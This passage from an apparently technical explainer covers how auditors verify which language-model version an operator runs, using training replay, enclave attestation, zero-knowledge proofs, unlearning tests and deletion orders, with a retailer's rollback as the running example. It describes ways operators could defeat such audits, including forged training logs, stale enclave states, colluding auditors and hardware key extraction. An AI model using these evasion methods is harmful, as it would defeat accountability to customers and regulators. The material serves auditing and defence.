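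Sampling may not save time on a run of only 100 steps. An audit of every step took 766 seconds and repeated 395 steps, because the software replayed overlapping intervals separately. At that speed, repeating all 100 steps once in order would probably take about 194 seconds, less than the ordinary audit with 37 draws. Sampling makes more sense for long runs, where the auditor can skip most of the training.

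Using matching GPUs and software, Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced all 2,100 training steps they tried on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The settings and records that made this possible increased training time for the 7-billion-weight model by 13.4% to 49.9%, with larger increases for longer texts.

The retailer could adopt the method more easily if it trained adapters. If a night's training took 2,000 steps, saving the full 980 GB training state every five steps would take 392 TB a night. An adapter and its training state take 4.9 GB, so the total would be about 2 TB, and the retailer could delete most of it after the audit. The auditor would also have to see the training examples for the replayed steps, which are customers' conversations.

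Replay can't detect harmful examples that the company openly recorded and used as agreed. Xia and colleagues ran simulations in which, as they expected, the audit caught such examples 0% of the time. The retailer's training on night 140 would also pass, because it applied the contractor's grades correctly. After staff discovered the fault, the auditor could still use the sealed records to check which nights listed the contractor's conversations.

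### What an operator can still hide

All these methods cover only what the operator has sealed. If the retailer edits the system prompt at noon and changes it back by evening, a nightly record will not show the version customers used in between. The retailer should seal a record at every deployment, and its serving software should not load a version without one. An outsider can partly check this by asking the assistant the same questions every day and looking for changes in its answers that don't match any sealed record.

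Deliberate deletion creates a similar loophole. A retailer that can't restore a drawn version might claim that it destroyed the version months ago to protect customers' privacy. The retailer should have to publish each deletion when it happens, so the auditor can exclude that version from later draws. Any other version the retailer can't produce then counts as a failure.

The design by Xia and colleagues does not cover collusion between the company and its auditor, which would also defeat a drill. A colluding auditor could reveal the date to the retailer, extend the deadline or overlook a wrong answer. Using public random numbers to choose the versions makes the choice harder to rig, and a second auditor can repeat a few of the restorations. But if both auditors depend on the retailer for their fees, the second may add little protection.

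The retailer could also pass the drill by restoring every drawn version on one old server that still has the original software and is looked after by the engineer who built it. The drill would then show only that this server works, while the fifty servers that answer customers might be unable to load the same files. To prevent this, the auditor can insist that the retailer use its normal deployment system and a small share of real traffic, as in its own drills, and can then send the restored version questions through ordinary customer accounts. The retailer shouldn't expose customers to versions with known security holes, so it can drill those only on isolated machines, and the auditor should count them separately.

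## Proof by secure hardware and by cryptography

To catch a faked restoration in a drill, the auditor has to load some of the sealed files on a separate machine. ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, requires even more access, including to training states and data. The retailer might refuse both, since anyone who copies its weights can run the model without paying for it. Without handing over the weights, it could instead use a processor that signs a list of the files it has loaded, or send the auditor a mathematical proof that an answer came from the committed weights.

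### How attestation works

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. The retailer's administrators can start and stop the program, but they should not be able to read or change it. An attestation is a statement, signed by the processor, of which software and model it has loaded. An auditor could use one to check for the night-139 version as follows:

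1. The auditor sends the enclave a new random number.
2. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes the firmware and the program. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The program receives the encrypted model files, decrypts them and hashes them too.
4. The processor signs the measurements, the model's hash and the random number with a built-in key that nobody should be able to extract.
5. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, confirms that the measurements belong to an approved program, and compares the model's hash with the one published for night 139.

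Without the random number, the retailer could send a copy of last month's attestation. The measurements are needed because a program could be written to report a false model hash. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), attestation by itself certifies only which binary code a remote machine is running. Somebody therefore has to read the approved program and confirm that it hashes what it loads. The program should also hash the prompts, filters and retrieval index, or the retailer could change them without affecting the attestation.

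The auditor also needs to know that customers' questions reach the attested enclave. The program therefore creates a pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in the attestation. The customer's app encrypts each question with that key, so only this enclave can read it.

### Apple's public log of permitted software

Apple introduced a system of this kind in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the main steps:

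1. Apple enters the measurements of every release in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. It publishes the software within 90 days of the entry, so that outside researchers can inspect it.
3. Each server attests to the software it is running.
4. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

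Since every device makes this check, Apple can't run the approved software only for auditors. The routing information sent with each request leaves out anything that identifies the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. This makes it hard to send one person's requests to a compromised server, although the encrypted request may contain personal details. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency and start a published release on their own Macs.

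Under this design, the retailer's log would contain both the night-139 and night-200 versions, because the retailer approved both at the time. An app that accepted any logged version would therefore still accept the faulty night-200 version after the rollback. To prevent this, the retailer would need to add a log entry at the rollback that withdraws night 200 and names night 139 as the current version, and the app should accept only the current version.

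Customers who use the retailer's website would get less protection. Apple noted in 2024 that browsers had no widely deployed way to make such a check. Apple also writes the software on the phones that check its servers, so its users still have to trust the company for that part of the check.

### An audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for an auditor to test a model without seeing its weights, and for the operator to host the test without seeing the questions. Both check the enclave's attestation, then send the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. Another enclave later serves the model to users and attaches an attestation to each answer, which links the answer to the model's hash and the published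 score.

In the retailer's case, the auditor's refund tests could serve as the questions. The retailer could not prepare the night-139 version for questions it had never seen, and customers could confirm that their answers came from the version that passed.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with weights stored in 4 bits. They compared it with a 16-bit copy on a graphics card:

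| | Enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost 48 times as much per token as the graphics card. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the figure for the processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes 109 seconds, which is too slow for customer support. But the enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, and most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on graphics cards that support enclaves.

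### Old states that look current

An enclave usually loses its memory when it stops, so a program that needs to keep data between runs has to save it, encrypted, on the operator's disk. The operator can't read or alter the file, but can keep old copies and supply one at the next start.

Suppose the retailer's assistant runs in an enclave, and staff correct the note that promised a customer $60 after the rollback is done. On Wednesday the machine restarts, and someone supplies Monday's copy of the notes. The file decrypts because the same enclave wrote it. The auditor sees an attestation with the right program and model, but the assistant is again reading the false promise.

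A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down, prevents this. Each time the program saves the notes, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. If Monday's file contains 41 and the counter is now at 57, the program rejects the file.

If the retailer has a good reason to return to Monday's notes, the program should check that authorised staff have signed the request, then save the content of file 41 as file 58 instead of lowering the counter, with a record of who ordered the return. An auditor can then distinguish an authorised rollback from an attack. Update systems similarly permit a rollback by signing a new list with a higher number.

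A counter can cause a program to reject its only good copy of a file. This happens if the power fails after the program raises the counter but before it saves the file, because the newest saved file then has a number that is too low. Hardware counters can also be slow or wear out, so a program whose notes change thousands of times a day may have to save the changes in groups. An attacker could still undo any changes made since the last save.

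A program that keeps no data between sessions largely avoids the problem. Apple's servers delete a user's data after answering. Schnabl and colleagues start every session in a new enclave with empty memory, but their published protocols omit protection against replayed messages, which they say a real deployment would need.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

An operator often owns the machines that produce its attestations, so it has the opportunity and a motive to tamper with them. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves, including BadRAM, from 2025. BadRAM makes two memory addresses refer to the same memory cell, so an attacker can use one address to tamper with data protected at the other. AMD responded with a firmware update.

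Other academic teams showed in 2025 that someone with access to a server could insert an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. One team recovered keys that processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an operator could sign a false statement that the night-139 version was running in an enclave. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

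An auditor should therefore ask who has physical access to the machines. Renting enclaves from an independent cloud company makes tampering by the retailer harder, but the auditor must then trust that company. Apple photographs server components at high resolution during manufacture, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers reach the data centre. Apple (2026) also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined management's statement about the controls over preparing these servers for service between May 2025 and April 2026.

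In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company does not rely on enclaves alone there. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, the attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable list of the machines, and it can add entries but not change existing ones. However, users now depend on hardware and firmware from more companies.

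### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the computation's secret inputs. The auditor doesn't need to trust the machine that produced it.

Such proofs can be quick to check because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose someone claims that

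A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and AB = C = (19 22; 43 50),

where semicolons separate the rows. A checker can choose a random vector, such as r = (1, 10), and compare A(Br) with Cr. Here Br = (65, 87), and both results are (239, 543). If the last entry of C had been 51, the second result would have been (239, 553), and the check would have failed.

For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 550 billion individual multiplications, and the check takes about 200 million. If the checker picks the entries of r from about two billion values and uses suitable arithmetic, a wrong product passes at most about one time in two billion. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks and also cover the model's other calculations. Zero-knowledge proof systems also mask the values, so the checker doesn't learn the matrices.

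South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to test scores. In the retailer's case, the method would work as follows:

1. The retailer converts the model into a circuit, a large set of equations that hold only if every calculation is correct.
2. It publishes a hash of the weights.
3. It runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that weights with this hash gave the answer.
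4. It publishes the proofs together with the score.
5. Later, a customer or auditor can challenge any answer, and the retailer has to prove that the same weights can produce it.

The retailer can answer customers immediately and produce proofs afterward. South and colleagues point out that a late proof is slightly weaker, because it shows that the operator has a model that can give the answer, but not that this model gave it at the time. This matters after a rollback because, if a customer asked for a gift-wrap colour and the night-200 version answered "blue", the retailer could probably prove that the night-139 version can answer "blue" too.

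The retailer can close this gap by fixing the random numbers used to choose each word, for example with a seed that depends on a number from the customer's app. The night-139 version then has only one possible answer to a given question. If the night-200 version gave a different answer, the retailer couldn't prove that it came from the night-139 version.

### What proofs cost for large models

Early proofs were far too slow for a language model. South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove one step of a model with 250,000 weights, and 2.69 seconds to check the proof. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, later reduced the proving time for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to about 22 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, with proofs of under 4 KB for each part of a layer. It projects a time of about two minutes for a model of GPT-2's size, but it measured complete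 layers only for much smaller models.

Systems from late 2026 handle models of a practical size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produced proofs for text generated by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, on a single GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured the main parts of a proof for models with up to 13 billion weights.

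| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 weights | One step | 46 minutes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion weights | Main calculations for 512 tokens | 131 seconds, plus committing to the weights |
| Solberg | 32 billion weights | All 4,096 tokens of a text | 92.5 seconds |
| Solberg | 32 billion weights | All 16,384 tokens of a text | 398 seconds |
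| FlashProve, according to Solberg | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 |

Solberg puts the price of the 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If price and proving time grow in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for the retailer's 70-billion-weight model would cost about 14 cents and take 3.4 minutes. Proving all 100,000 daily conversations, at 4,096 tokens each, would cost $14,000 a day and keep about 234 GPUs busy.

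Checking a random sample is much cheaper. For about $42, the auditor could choose 300 conversations after the retailer had answered them and ask for proofs. If the night-200 version had answered 2% of all conversations, the auditor would have only a 0.2% chance of missing it, provided its answers differed from those the night-139 version would have given.

However, Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and the retailer would reach that number in 67 days at 300 proofs a day. A retailer that wants to keep its weights secret needs a system like FlashProve. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as an ordinary server takes to read it. According to Solberg, FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice of words, and it can use one commitment to the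 weights for at most 688,127 batches.

Computing the commitment also takes time, 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights in *zkLLMPoT*. At that rate, the retailer would need 2.4 to 2.8 hours to commit to each night's version.

Both FlashProve and Solberg's system also require the operator to replace the model with a slightly different version that uses exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary servers round their calculations differently from one run to the next. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two Qwen3 models, scores on two standard tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The retailer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers from the start, because it couldn't reliably prove answers the ordinary version had already given.

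Song proposes leaving the ordinary model in place and checking a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. The commitment would cover the weights, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. But by default the method tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, and it may not distinguish one night's version from the next if their calculations differ by less than normal rounding. Song's main test took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The mathematical argument that this form of the proof hides the weights is unfinished.

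### Which claims each method supports

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The chip maker, the approved program, and whoever guards the machines | The cryptography, and the software that checks the proof |
| Approximate cost | Perhaps five times ordinary use, if graphics cards perform as expected | Around 40 to 90 times the ordinary computation |
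| A saved version exists | Yes, when an enclave loads it | Yes, when the operator proves a new answer from it |
| The operator can restore it in time | Only in a timed drill | Only in a timed drill, and the proof adds delay |
| It is the version now running | Yes, for customers whose app checks | Yes, for proven answers with fixed random choices |
| Nothing of the withdrawn version remains | No | No |

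For the retailer, attestation is more practical for everyday traffic, while cryptographic proofs make more sense for a few disputed answers or a test score that many people will rely on. In a surprise drill, the retailer could load the version drawn for the drill into an enclave and send the auditor the attestation instead of the files.

Neither method can rule out a second service. The retailer could run the night-139 version in an enclave for customers who use its app, while the night-200 version answers everyone who writes through the website. As a partial check, the enclave can sign a daily count of its conversations. If it handled 80,000 and the retailer's customer records show 100,000, something else handled the other 20,000. A dishonest retailer could leave those conversations out of its records, so an app that refuses any answer without a valid attestation is a more reliable protection.

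A valid attestation or proof also can't guarantee that the night-139 version will exist tomorrow. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) notes that cryptography can't force a server to forget a user's request. Cryptography can't force the retailer to keep a file either. The retailer could delete its stored copy an hour after the auditor's check and lose the copy in the enclave's memory at the next restart. An auditor who needs the version to be available next month has to ask for it again then, on a date the retailer can't predict.

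## Showing that a withdrawn model or its data is gone

The retailer can prove that it still has the night-139 files by producing them, but it has no comparable way to prove that the night-200 files are gone. The 140 GB of weights fit on a portable drive, and copying them leaves the original unchanged. An auditor would have to search every disk, backup and laptop that the files might have reached. Even if the auditor found no copy, there could still be one somewhere nobody searched.

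Removing a customer's conversations at her request is a second problem, because the retailer can delete the text from all its databases and still be running a model that learned from it.

### Why a training log can't prove that a record was never used

The retailer might tell this customer that it has retrained the assistant without her conversations, and give an auditor the new weights and a training log that doesn't list those conversations. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the weights nor the log proves the retailer's claim, because different data can produce the same weights.

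A model with a single weight is enough to show this. It predicts how many items a customer will return by multiplying the number she ordered by the weight, currently 0.5. If training minimizes half the squared error, the gradient for each record is (0.5 × ordered − returned) × ordered.

| Batch | Customer | Ordered | Returned | Gradient | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 4 | 1 | 4 | |
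| First | B | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | C | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Second | D | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.4. If customer A wants her record removed, the retailer can leave the model unchanged and replace the first batch with the second in its log. Anyone who repeats the logged step will still get 0.4.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a language model, the averages would have to match for billions of weights at once, so an exact match is very unlikely. But a verifier who allows for rounding will also accept a near match, and they found near matches with a simple search:

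1. Draw examples at random from the data that remains after removing the unwanted record.
2. Make many candidate batches from them.
3. Calculate the weights that each batch would produce, and keep the batch whose result is closest to the next weights in the real log.

They tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, the forged step ended about 10⁻⁶ away from the recorded weights. Large batches make forging easier because the average over many examples depends little on which ones they are. If σ² is the total variance of the gradients of single examples, the average over a batch of b examples lies at least ε from the overall mean with a probability of at most

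σ²/(bε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000.

A thief who wants to pass off a stolen model as his own has to invent a whole training log, but the retailer already has a genuine one and needs to change only the steps that used the customer's conversations.

The argument also undermines a common test of approximate unlearning, which measures how close the adjusted weights are to those of a retrained model. If data without the record could have produced the original weights, an operator could leave the weights unchanged and still claim to have unlearned the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the operator followed a particular procedure designed for outside inspection.

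### Catching a forged log

Forging matters in practice only if its errors are as small as the differences between honest reruns. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both on four small models. In 32-bit arithmetic, honest reruns on the same hardware ended at most about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded weights. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest error from an honest rerun. In the coarser bfloat16 format, forging errors were still 100 times as large.

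The retailer would have an easier task, since it might need to replace only one conversation in a batch. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one example in 100 and used bfloat16, the forging error varied widely from step to step but was sometimes about the same size as the honest one. A developer has to forge every step that used the record, which is only one step if training uses each conversation once. Forging worked best on examples that the model already predicted well, because their gradients are small, which also means they change the model least.

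An auditor who uses different equipment from the developer has to accept larger errors. For the digit model, Suliman and colleagues found differences of about 10⁻⁸ between reruns on one type of GPU, but up to 10⁻⁶ between two types with deterministic settings. With a limit of 10⁻⁸, the auditor would reject an honest developer who had used the other type of GPU, but a limit of 10⁻⁶ would be about as large as the error Thudi and colleagues achieved with large batches.

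With matching hardware, software and settings, honest reruns can be identical, so the auditor can reject any difference. Baluta and colleagues studied this strict case in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They give conditions that an auditor can check quickly on a saved training state. If the conditions hold, they rule out a forgery at that step. The conditions held at every state the researchers sampled. Suliman and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only the known forging methods, which choose replacements from the existing data.

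A forger might instead invent new data. For fully connected networks, a simple type of neural network, Suliman and colleagues proved that no two single examples can have the same gradient, but that infinitely many different batches sometimes can. They constructed such batches of images, but their method doesn't guarantee that pixel values stay within the permitted range, and they suspect that finding valid images is computationally infeasible. Finding valid text is presumably no easier, because a forger can't change a word by a tiny amount.

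Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable data points are. Under mild assumptions, the volume of points that imitate a given gradient to within ε is at most proportional to

ε^((d−r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d is 102 and r is 2, halving ε divides this limit by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Dixit and colleagues expect forged data to look so unusual that statistical tests could detect it. However, the search by Thudi and colleagues uses genuine training examples, which would look normal one by one. An auditor would have to catch those forgeries by their larger errors.

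Forging depends on the freedom to choose which examples go into each batch, and the retailer can also remove that freedom by sealing the order of its training examples every night. The auditor can then require an exact replay in that order, with only the customer's conversations left out, and reject any other change to a batch.

A cryptographic proof could show that the retailer followed this procedure without revealing the data. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) proposes such proofs for models that many parties train together. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging. The proof has to cover both the arithmetic and how the operator chose each batch. Otherwise, as Thudi and colleagues warn, an operator could give a valid proof of a calculation on data it had picked to imitate the deleted record.

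### Testing the model for traces of deleted records

An auditor who can't inspect the training can test the model. Language models usually predict text they trained on better than similar text they didn't, so a membership test compares the model's errors on the deleted records with its errors on records never used in training. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the test rates a random deleted record as more likely to be training data than a random unused one. Evaluators often treat a score near 0.5, which guessing would give, as a sign that unlearning worked.

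Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this assumption on models whose history they knew. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records each, then fine-tuned the same base models again without 200 of the records. The retrained models had not learned from those 200 during fine-tuning, so a sound test should give a score near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder accepted scores from 0.45 to 0.55.

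| Records | Score for retrained Llama-3.2-1B | Score for retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers (ArxivMIA) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Passages from books (BookMIA) | 0.122 | 0.257 |

With a score of 0.122, the test distinguished the omitted passages from the unseen ones in about 88% of pairs, although fine-tuning had used neither. An auditor relying on this test would have accused an operator that had done what the customer asked.

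The likely cause is that the two groups of passages came from different kinds of books. The benchmark groups its books by whether the base models had probably seen them in their original training, not whether the fine-tuning used them. When Gulati and Wunder compared the omitted passages with unused ones from the same group of books, Qwen's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They didn't repeat this check for Llama.

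The retailer could make the same mistake by comparing the customer's conversations from March with other people's from September, because the test might detect a change of season. It could avoid this by leaving a few random conversations out of each night's training and, with those customers' consent, keeping them for comparison.

Even a valid membership test can mislead, because a ruined model predicts everything badly and so can't distinguish the deleted records. Gulati and Wunder therefore require an unlearned model to meet three criteria at once, in a run without numerical failures:

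- The membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The error on the deleted records has risen by at least half as much as exact retraining would raise it, while the error on the retained records has moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has risen by no more than 10% on retained records and on separate test records.

Suppose the average error on the deleted records is 2.0 before unlearning and 2.4 after exact retraining. An approximate method that raises it to 2.3 achieves 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the intended change, which is enough. But if it also raises the error on the retained records from 2.0 to 2.1, the side effect is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, of the intended change, which is too much. Perplexity is e raised to the average error, so perplexity on the retained records is multiplied by e^0.1, a 10.5% increase, and the model fails the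 perplexity criterion too.

Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods on Llama with the scientific abstracts, where the membership test had proved valid. One trains in reverse on the deleted records while training normally on the retained records, and the other two push the model away from the deleted records in more controlled ways. Exact retraining met all the criteria in all three runs, but no tested setting of the approximate methods did. In one series of reverse-training tests, four of the seven strengths produced an average membership score close to 0.5 but raised perplexity on the retained records at least twelvefold. Gulati and Wunder also tried approximate methods on Qwen with the book passages, where the original comparison was invalid.

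These results come from particular settings and models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so better methods or tuning might succeed. For a retailer that trains adapters, though, exact retraining may be practical. In these experiments it took 150 optimizer steps, compared with 186 for the original fine-tuning. The retailer could then deploy the retrained model.

Nightly training complicates any such test. When Gulati and Wunder trained the Llama model on 200 new records without removing anything, the error on the records marked for deletion still rose by 13% of the amount that exact retraining would cause. The auditor should therefore test the model after the deletion but before ordinary training resumes.

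The most informative tests need both the old model and the new one. The two best detectors in the study compared the models from before and after the deletion to identify deleted records, and they ranked a deleted record above a retained one more than 99% of the time. But if only about one record in a hundred had been deleted, between a fifth and two-thirds of the records they flagged would be false alarms.

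*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a model's outputs can pass common unlearning tests even when its internal representation of the data has not changed. The paper proposes comparing the internal calculations of the original and updated models. On image-recognition models, this comparison gave the right verdict about 95% to 99% of the time. The method requires someone to keep the original model until the check is finished. Until then, an employee with both models and a list of customers might be able to work out who had asked for deletion.

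### Proofs of secure erasure

For a small device, a verifier can get much closer to proof that a file is gone. Perito and Tsudik described how in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010):

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites everything else.
3. The device sends the data back, or sends a short code calculated from all of it with a key that arrives last.

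Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly kept an old file wouldn't have room for all the random data. The verifier has to send the data in full, because a device given only a short seed could keep the file and generate the data when needed.

Suppose an isolated server has 1,000 GB of storage and the retailer claims to have wiped the night-200 weights from it. An auditor can fill the server with random data at 1.25 GB a second in about 13 minutes. If the retailer has secretly kept the 140 GB of weights there, the server has to discard 14% of the random data. If the auditor then requests 30 randomly chosen blocks of that data, there is a 1% chance that the server still has them all.

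The method works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and can stop it from getting outside help. The retailer could remove a disk before the test, or store the missing data on a second server. A company with a data centre and a cloud account has no fixed limit on its memory, so this method can't show that the company as a whole has no copy.

A proof of erasure is more useful for a single machine with a known amount of storage. For example, if the auditor loads the retailer's weights on a separate machine during a surprise drill, the retailer could ask for one before that machine leaves the room.

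### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models despite these difficulties. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo storage app Ever could recognize faces. According to EPIC (2021), a privacy organization, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. The company had instead turned it on automatically for most users, with no way to turn it off.

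Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete:

- photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days
- numerical descriptions of users' faces, unless the users had expressly consented, within 90 days
- any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users, also within 90 days.

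For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and further sworn reports, interview employees who agreed to talk, and have its staff pose as customers. The order does not require a technical test of whether the models are gone.

A sworn statement gives managers a strong reason not to lie, but they can still be wrong. An employee may have copied a model to a test server years earlier and then left the company. The statement is more convincing if it lists the destroyed versions, every place where the company stored them and the people who searched for copies.

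The FTC had not always demanded this. Harvard JOLT Digest reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, contrasted the order with earlier Google and Facebook settlements. Those companies paid $170 million and $5 billion, respectively, but did not have to give up algorithms developed with improperly obtained data.

Later US settlements used the same remedy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms it had developed with them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them.

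In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model for Apple that scored how likely users were to have too little money for a payment. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

European regulators may also order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the whole model, according to Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. The Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if they are satisfied that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it, and they can examine the developer's tests and documentation to decide.

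### When a deletion order covers the saved versions

Suppose the retailer is ordered to destroy every model it developed "in whole or in part" with the customer's conversations, and the first of those conversations entered training on night 30. Each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, so the order covers all 171 versions from night 30 to night 200, including the night-139 version now answering customers. The retailer could keep only the original model and the first 29 nightly versions.

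The order would presumably also cover full training states and adapters, and the read-only copy of the night-200 version that investigators are using. The published hashes can stay, because they don't contain the model. The retailer has several ways to limit the damage, and can combine them:

| Approach | What the retailer can still restore | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely delete versions after 30 nights | The original model and the past month's versions | It can't recover from a fault that staff notice late |
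| Train separate adapters on separate groups of customers | Adapters that never used the customer's data | Several adapters have to work together on each answer |
| Rebuild the later versions without her data | A new version for every night | About 29 days of computing |
| Encrypt each version with its own key | Every version whose key survives | Losing a key by accident destroys a good version |
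| Keep affected versions only where the law requires it | Nothing for customers, but investigators keep their evidence | Her data stays in storage for longer |

A short retention period reduces the number of versions that a deletion order can cover, but it would not have helped with the contractor's bad examples, which went unnoticed for 60 nights. With a 30-night limit, every recent version would have contained the fault, and the retailer would have had to go back to the original model.

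Rebuilding preserves the most. The retailer would start from the full training state of night 28 and repeat 172 nights of training without her conversations, which takes 688 hours at four hours a night. It could replace the whole series by saving a new version after each repeated night. It should leave out the contractor's examples at the same time. The rebuilt versions would have new hashes and would never have served customers, so the retailer would have to test them before relying on any in an emergency.

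Encryption makes the deletion itself much faster. If the retailer encrypts each version with a separate key when it saves it, destroying a 32-byte key makes every encrypted copy of that version unreadable, including those on forgotten backup tapes. Destroying the key doesn't affect unencrypted copies, such as the weights loaded on the fifty servers or stored on their disks for quick rollback. The auditor would also have to believe that nobody had copied the key.

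The retailer could split the key with the auditor so that decryption requires both parts. If the auditor destroys its part, the retailer can't decrypt the remaining files, provided it never kept the complete key or an unencrypted copy. But until then, the retailer would depend on the auditor for every emergency rollback. It could arrange for the auditor's part to be available around the clock, or use split keys only for older versions it rarely needs.

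Sometimes the law requires a company to keep a model it would otherwise have to destroy. The Everalbum order allowed this, for example when a government agency asked for the material or the company needed to preserve evidence for a court case. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and to send another sworn statement within 30 days after the obligation ended. The retailer could treat the night-200 version the same way if investigators had a legal claim to it, but just wanting to be able to roll back would probably not qualify.

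The order of the work matters because the best tests of a deletion need the old model. The retailer could proceed as follows:

1. List every version that used the data and every place where copies are stored, including other companies.
2. Rebuild the versions it needs without the data.
3. Let the auditor compare the old and rebuilt models.
4. Move customers to a rebuilt version that passes.
5. Destroy the old versions and their keys, and ask recipients outside the company to do the same.
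6. Publish the hashes of the destroyed versions.
7. Search the company's storage for files with those hashes.

The search in the last step can find exact copies that the retailer's staff had forgotten or never knew about. It would miss a copy that someone had encrypted, saved in another format or changed by a single bit. The retailer also has to destroy any later models that someone could use to reconstruct the old weights. Horwitz and colleagues did this kind of reconstruction from models with merged adapters.

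## What the law requires and what evidence would meet it

Regulators rarely order a company to destroy a model. More often, the law requires that someone be able to stop a system, take it off the market or reset it. Very few rules require an operator to be able to return to an earlier version, so a company can comply with most rules without a working rollback.

### Scope and dates of the EU AI Act

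The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. The EU amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants. The retailer's customer-support assistant probably isn't high-risk. But suppose the retailer also has a model that ranks job applicants, and trains it every night on which applicants its recruiters chose to interview.

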